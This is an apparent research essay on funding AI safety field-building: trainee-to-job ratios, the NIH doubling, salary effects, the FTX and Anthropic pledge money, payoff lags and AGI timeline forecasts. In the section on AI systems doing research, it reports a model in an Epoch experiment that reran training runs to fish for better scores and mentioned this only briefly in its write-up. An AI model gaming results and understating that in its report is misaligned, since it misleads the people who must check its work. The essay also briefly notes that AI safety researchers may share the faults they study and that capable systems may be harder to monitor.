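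Employers describe a tighter limit than the training programmes do. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that even organisations with the money to hire juniors lacked senior people to supervise them, so many would take only people who needed little supervision. They relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted, and some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has an interest in the subject, but the interviewees had little reason to pretend they couldn't use more staff.

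If the field grows by 25% in a year from the 1,100 people McAleese counted, it will add 275 posts. Over the same year, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships, so there will be about one new post for every eight of them. This ratio understates fellows' chances, because McAleese probably missed many people, some existing posts will fall vacant, and some fellows do more than one programme. Even with twice as many posts, most fellows would not get one. Paying for more fellowships won't enlarge the field much unless somebody also pays for jobs and finds people to supervise the new staff.

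MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* similarly says that money is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. MATS added a track for founders and managers for autumn 2026. Kidd had already asked the field to value founders more, and a good manager may now help the field more than another good researcher would.

### When the NIH doubled its budget

The best-documented case of sudden growth in research money is much larger. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. That is 14% a year, which is fast for government but slower than almost any estimate of AI safety's growth. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied how the doubling affected scientists' careers.

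Then it stopped. The budget rose by 3% in 2004, by 2.2% in 2005 and not at all in the next two years, while research became more expensive. The table shows what happened to the NIH's main grants for individual scientists and their teams:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
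| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

Success rates held up during the doubling because the number of grants grew about as fast as the number of applications. In 2006 the NIH made slightly fewer of these grants than in 1998 (6,061 against 6,266) but received 43% more applications. Some of the extra applications came from scientists who had already applied and, as the odds got worse, sent in more proposals to keep their laboratories open.

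#### Why stopping hurts

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in factories:

researchers this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it doubles over five years at a steady rate, it takes in about 199 newcomers in the first year and 346 in the fifth. Once it reaches 2,000 and stops growing, it needs only 100 a year. Openings for newcomers fall by about 70% even though nobody has cut the field, and the students who joined during the boom are still finishing their training. In the NIH's case, the budget also fell in real terms, which made things worse.

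The same calculation shows a steeper drop in newcomers for AI safety. If the field starts with 1,100 people, grows by 40% in a year and loses 5% of them, it takes in 495 newcomers. If it then stops growing, it needs only 77 the next year to replace those who leave.

Growing quickly is also disruptive. Opening a laboratory disrupts the people who have to hire staff and buy equipment, and Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired, hiring 100 people in one year causes five times as much disruption as hiring 20 a year for five years. They cite studies showing that the costs of such disruption are large for research, but the square is a convenient assumption, not something they measured at the NIH.

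#### Did the extra money buy more science?

It is hard to tell how much doubling the NIH's budget increased research output. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories kept rising at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not take a larger share of American scientific papers. Another study that Freeman and Van Reenen cite compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed them. Winning led to only slightly more publications, though it helped younger scientists more. But papers can improve in quality without increasing in number, and nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling.

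Longer-term evidence is more favourable to research spending. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified the significant changes in research funding at five American agencies since the Second World War. They found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. The NIH may therefore have got good value from a larger budget and still wasted some of it by growing so abruptly.

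For AI safety, the NIH's experience is mainly a warning against stopping suddenly. First-time applicants fared about as well in 2003, after five years of rapid growth, as they had in 1998. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth because they want a permanently larger body of research. A funder who expects transformative AI in five years has less use for research capacity that lasts 30 years, and might reasonably pay more to build capacity sooner. If that funder is wrong about the date and runs out of money, much of the harm will fall on young researchers.

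### When extra money raises salaries

Extra money can also raise researchers' pay instead of buying more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) notes that most research spending goes on salaries. It takes years to become a scientist, so when the government spends more on research, employers compete for roughly the same people. Using American wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in jobs related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well such spending works may be 30% to 50% too high.

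How much goes into pay depends on how readily people respond to it. Economists measure this by the elasticity of supply, *e*, the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1%. If the total salary budget grows by a factor of *m*, then:

growth in people = *m*^(*e* / (1 + *e*))

growth in pay = *m*^(1 / (1 + *e*))

If donors triple the budget and *e* is 2, the field gets about 2.1 times as many people on 1.4 times the pay. If *e* is 0.5, it gets only 1.4 times as many people, on 2.1 times the pay.

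In AI safety, *e* is probably high for beginners and low for their supervisors. Thousands of people apply for three-month places at MATS, which offers a stipend of $19,200 for summer 2027, so MATS could fill many more places without raising the stipend. People who can lead a research team are scarce, and AI companies want them too. Some of the money for senior posts will therefore go into higher salaries, at least until today's juniors gain experience. The higher pay may still help the field by keeping good people in it or attracting people who would otherwise have stayed at AI companies.

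Goolsbee also points out that when the government hires scientists, it raises what every employer has to pay them, so firms that get no public money do less research. A large grant to one AI safety nonprofit could have the same effect on smaller ones. But if the nonprofit hires people from teams that make AI more powerful, many donors would count the loss to those teams as a benefit.

### The FTX Future Fund

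AI safety went through a small boom and bust in 2022, when FTX went bankrupt months after its Future Fund had awarded the field about $32 million. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nonprofits lost promised grants they had counted on. Some that had already received money faced clawbacks, which are demands to return it so that a bankrupt company can repay its creditors.

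The damage resembled what happened at the NIH. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects, and more applicants then competed for about as much money as before. Groups had to meet a higher standard to get grants, including some that had never dealt with FTX.

The field recovered fairly quickly. On McAleese's list, the number of new technical groups fell in 2023 but was higher in 2024 than in 2022. The list omits projects that had already closed, so it understates how many people were hurt when the Future Fund collapsed. But the Future Fund's awards were small compared with what Coefficient Giving now commits, and a similar collapse today would hurt far more people.

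### The pledges from Anthropic

A much larger sum may be on its way. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer put the pledges at $37.8 billion, using a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of a company then valued at $380 billion. Anthropic went public on November 19. By the end of that day it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. With the same 1.8%, the sum becomes:

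7 × 1.8% × $1,750 billion × 80% ≈ $176 billion

The founders' actual stakes are smaller. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports from it that each founder holds about 240 million shares. That is about 1.3% of the company at the first day's closing price. The value of the pledges then depends on the share price:

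| Share price | Each founder's stake | 80% of all seven stakes |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $20 billion | $112 billion |
| About $97, first day's close | $23 billion | $131 billion |
| About $120, December 4 | $29 billion | $162 billion |

The shares also fell below $83 within a week of the IPO, as Fortune reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* So the value of the pledges has varied by more than $50 billion in about two weeks, nearly 30 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

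Anthropic's founders may also give much less than the table suggests, since nobody can force them to keep their pledges. They may also give slowly. Insiders usually agree not to sell shares for some months after a company goes public, and founders often prefer to sell gradually after that. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

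Much of the money will probably go to other causes, such as global health and political campaigns. Some AI safety groups would have to refuse their share. METR, for example, doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, to remain impartial. Groups that campaign to halt AI development are unlikely to get much, since the donors' wealth depends on the industry.

Even a small part of the pledged money would strain the field's capacity to spend it. Suppose the pledges are worth $131 billion, the founders give the money away over 20 years, and a quarter goes to AI safety. That comes to about $1.6 billion a year, nearly as much as all the main donors expect to give in 2026. At $47 million per grantmaker, the rate Mendel's team reached in 2025, distributing it would take about 35 more grantmakers, and there are perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. At $500,000 per person, it would pay for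 about 3,300 people. A field of 1,100 growing at 25% a year would need about six years to add that many.

This money carries less risk of being clawed back than FTX's did. Jeff Kaufman, a donor who has written about the flotation, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. Gifts the founders had not yet made could still shrink or vanish in the kind of crash Chen asked about.

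Donors could reduce that risk by letting the field spend money more slowly than it arrives. In *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each research grant for universities to save, so that they can support researchers when budgets stop growing. Weaver's grants at the Rockefeller Foundation worked in much the same way, letting scientists carry money over from one year to the next. AI safety nonprofits could keep similar reserves, but the money would not support any research until they spent it. A donor who expects transformative AI in four years would be saving money for a time when it might no longer help.

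## Whether new researchers arrive in time to matter

Training researchers, like keeping money in reserve, helps only if enough time remains. Newcomers to AI safety can do useful work before transformative AI arrives only if the years left exceed the payoff lag, which is the time between paying to bring someone into a field and that person's first useful work.

### How long earlier patrons waited

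Weaver's programme in molecular biology made its first grants in 1933 and had important results well before the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists George Beadle and Edward Tatum's research on how genes govern metabolism, which they published in 1941. The twenty years between the first grants and the DNA discovery are a poor measure of the programme's lag, partly because James Watson, who made the discovery with Francis Crick, was five years old in 1933. The programme did support King's College London, whose X-ray pictures of DNA the two men used, but other patrons had paid for much of the work, and a world war had interrupted it.

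| Field | First large grants | A result that mattered | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 1923 | Simon Kuznets's report on national income, 1934 | 11 |
| Molecular biology | 1933 | Beadle and Tatum's experiments, 1941 | 8 |
| Molecular biology | 1933 | Structure of DNA, 1953 | 20 |
| Soviet studies | 1946 | Merle Fainsod's *How Russia Is Ruled*, 1953 | 7 |
| Rice biotechnology | 1984 | DNA map of rice, 1988 | 4 |

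The number of years depends heavily on which result one picks. The National Bureau of Economic Research published estimates of national income in 1921, before Ruml joined the Memorial.

Most of these results came from people who were already experts. Fainsod was teaching at Harvard long before the university had a Russian centre. The Rockefeller Foundation persuaded some reluctant but well-qualified laboratories to work on rice, and the laboratories could borrow methods from the rest of molecular biology.

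Kuznets's case is closer to what AI safety's donors hope for. The Social Science Research Council gave him a fellowship in 1925, when he was about 24. His research under the fellowship became a book in 1930, and his report on national income reached the Senate in 1934. The lag between funding and results was therefore five years if measured to the book, or nine if measured to the report. He later won a Nobel Prize.

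### How soon AI safety trainees produce work

People who finish a short AI safety programme often publish within a year, though a steady job can take longer. In spring 2024, 36 fellows took part in an extension after the main MATS programme. According to MATS, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while a third were doing independent research, 22% were studying for PhDs and 17% had no job yet. Three-quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code, and about 43% had work accepted at a conference.

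The alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea of how publications build up. MATS lists the answers by each person's latest cohort. Combining each main programme with its extension gives these results:

| Latest programme | Replies | Any publication since | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
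| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% |

The people in the top row had only just finished or were still in an extension. Most fellows seem to publish something in well under a year and to get a paper into a top conference in perhaps 18 months. But the groups are tiny, and the true rates are probably lower because successful people were more likely to reply.

A publication may not be useful, and the fellow might have written it without the fellowship. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on 72 alumni of the first four programmes, 78% of whom were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Only 8% told MATS that the programme had made their publication much better.

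Two years is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to produce useful new researchers. That allows a few months to recruit a cohort, three months to train it, several more for people to find jobs, and about a year before others can rely on their work. An experienced software engineer may need less time, while someone who starts a PhD will probably need much more.

### When forecasters expect the deadline

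Forecasts from 2026 of when artificial general intelligence will arrive range from the following year to the second half of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a June survey that defined it roughly as AI that can do at least 90% of the useful tasks in desk jobs at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Together, these figures imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039.

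Metaculus forecasters expect it much sooner, under a different definition. In February they gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Both dates were two years later than in their forecast a year earlier.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole group thought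 this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down.

A superhuman AI researcher could exist years before AI can do most desk jobs, so the forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. None of them deserves much confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that experts and expert forecasters underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests, so its panel's dates may be too late. The AI Futures Project changes its dates every few months, and its latest change relies heavily on one estimate of how much AI has sped up work at one company.

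### How much AI research AI can do

That estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

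OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents completed research tasks unaided. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest. Performance also varied by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

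Agents do worse when they have to come up with an idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each and asked them to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a method that achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Newer models that seemed to remember the paper still failed to match its method.

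AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern in two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

These limits may not last. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The estimate was 40 minutes in 2024, about six hours in 2025 and about 12 hours in early 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure. The evidence makes a three-year deadline hard to dismiss, but a deadline in 2027 would require agents to get much better at open-ended research within a year.

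### A newcomer or an expert?

Suppose a new researcher funded today needs two years to start doing useful work, and only work done before the deadline counts. If the deadline is three years away, the new researcher would do one year of useful work and an existing expert hired today would do three. If it is eight years away, they would do six and eight years, and if it is 20 years away, 18 and 20.

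Metaculus's forecasts suggest rough odds of 25% for the short deadline, 25% for the middle one and 50% for the long one. The expected years of work are then:

newcomer: 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.5 × 18 = 10.75

expert: 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.75

The newcomer does 84% as much work as the expert. But nine of the newcomer's 10.75 years of work come from the case with the long deadline, where the donor had less reason to hurry.

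A year of work probably counts for more when few years remain, because everyone else has less time to do it. If the size of the field stays the same, one person's year is a share of its remaining work proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of years left. Valued this way, the expert scores 1 whatever the deadline, and the newcomer scores (*T* − 2)/*T*:

newcomer: 0.25 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.72

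Someone who thinks AI is also more dangerous if it comes soon might value a year at 1/*T*² instead, which makes a year of work count 44 times as much with three years left as with 20. The table shows the newcomer's value as a percentage of the expert's under each rule, for three sets of odds:

| Odds | Every year counts equally | 1/*T* | 1/*T*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel: 20% for 8 years, 80% for 20 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
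| Metaculus | 84% | 72% | 53% |
| 60% for one year, otherwise Metaculus | 75% | 29% | 4% |

The last row assumes that "probably in 2027" means a 60% chance, and that the deadline is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. With one year left, a newcomer does nothing useful and takes up an expert's time. But newcomers look nearly worthless only to someone who thinks the deadline is probably next year and also values work far more in that case. For anyone else, a newcomer is worth about 30% to 90% as much as an expert.

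With Metaculus's odds and the 1/*T* rule, shortening the lag to one year raises the newcomer's value from 72% to 86%, and lengthening it to five years lowers the value to 47%.

Assumptions about what the expert would otherwise have done can matter more. In the model, the expert would have done nothing for AI safety without the grant. If the grant instead moves the expert from another safety group, perhaps half of the work would have happened anyway, so the expert adds only 0.5, less than the newcomer's 0.72. But an expert who gets three times as much done in a year adds 1.5, well above the newcomer. Some newcomers would also have entered the field on their own. Donors should therefore probably look first for experts who are not yet working on AI safety, but they can't find enough of them to build a field.

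### Will AI systems do the work instead?

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), says such a system could also do safety and alignment research. A person funded in December 2026 would start useful work in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target. If OpenAI succeeds, donors may do better to buy computing power for a few experienced researchers than to train hundreds of new ones.

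Beginners also often learn by doing tasks that agents already do best, such as watching training runs or finding bugs. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects top technology companies to keep hiring few people with under a year's experience, and some experts cited AI as a reason. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, but the respondents use agents every day.

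On the other hand, someone has to decide what agents should work on and check the results. OpenAI found that people had intervened in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and that high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced. In Epoch's experiment, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would improve their scores. One wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

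Checking matters even more in safety research, because the AI system doing the work may have the faults it is supposed to find. Test scores usually reveal a bad training method, but a bad argument that a system is safe may look convincing until the system does something harmful. OpenAI says more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

If the deadline is short, a newcomer's value relative to an expert's depends heavily on which argument is right. Suppose the deadline is three years away and the newcomer finishes training in time to contribute only in the final year. If AI makes each trained person five times as productive that year, the newcomer contributes 5 and the expert 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, so the newcomer contributes 71% as much as the expert, compared with a third if AI had no effect. If AI systems replace human researchers that year, the newcomer contributes nothing and the expert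 contributes 2.

The evidence so far suggests that people will still be useful in the next year or two, but mainly those with good judgement. MATS reports that the people it interviewed in late 2025 already saw automation raising the standard for human contributions and making employers even more selective, which favours experts over beginners. Training programmes could teach people to choose problems and find mistakes in AI-written research, but nobody has shown that a three-month course can teach this.

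Agents may also make each new researcher more expensive. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than AI safety's donors committed per person in 2025. A nonprofit may need far less, but an AI safety researcher with little computing power could fall far behind researchers at AI companies.

### What would settle the matter

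MATS could measure the payoff lag much better by following everyone in a cohort, whether or not they answer surveys. It could use public records of jobs and papers to compare the summer 2026 fellows with waitlisted applicants who never got a place, and ask outside reviewers to judge the work without knowing who had been a fellow. With 126 offers and a waiting list of 63, the comparison would probably detect a difference of 20 percentage points in the share who do useful work, but not a difference of 10 points.

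Forecasts need dates and checkable outcomes. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, checked the forecasts in a survey about 2025. It should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project was right about superhuman AI researchers, and by April 2028 whether OpenAI has met its target. Epoch plans to repeat its experiment with other methods, which would show whether agents are getting better at having new ideas as well as carrying them out.

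Funders could decide in advance how to respond. For example, a funder might shift money from training to experts and computing if, before 2028, agents match a human method they have never seen, and expand training if agents still fall far short by then. Grantmakers could also predict how many people in each cohort will be doing useful work two years later, which would test their judgement as well as the programme.

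Two-year results for the summer 2026 fellows won't be available until the second half of 2028, so a donor who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will have to decide without those results.
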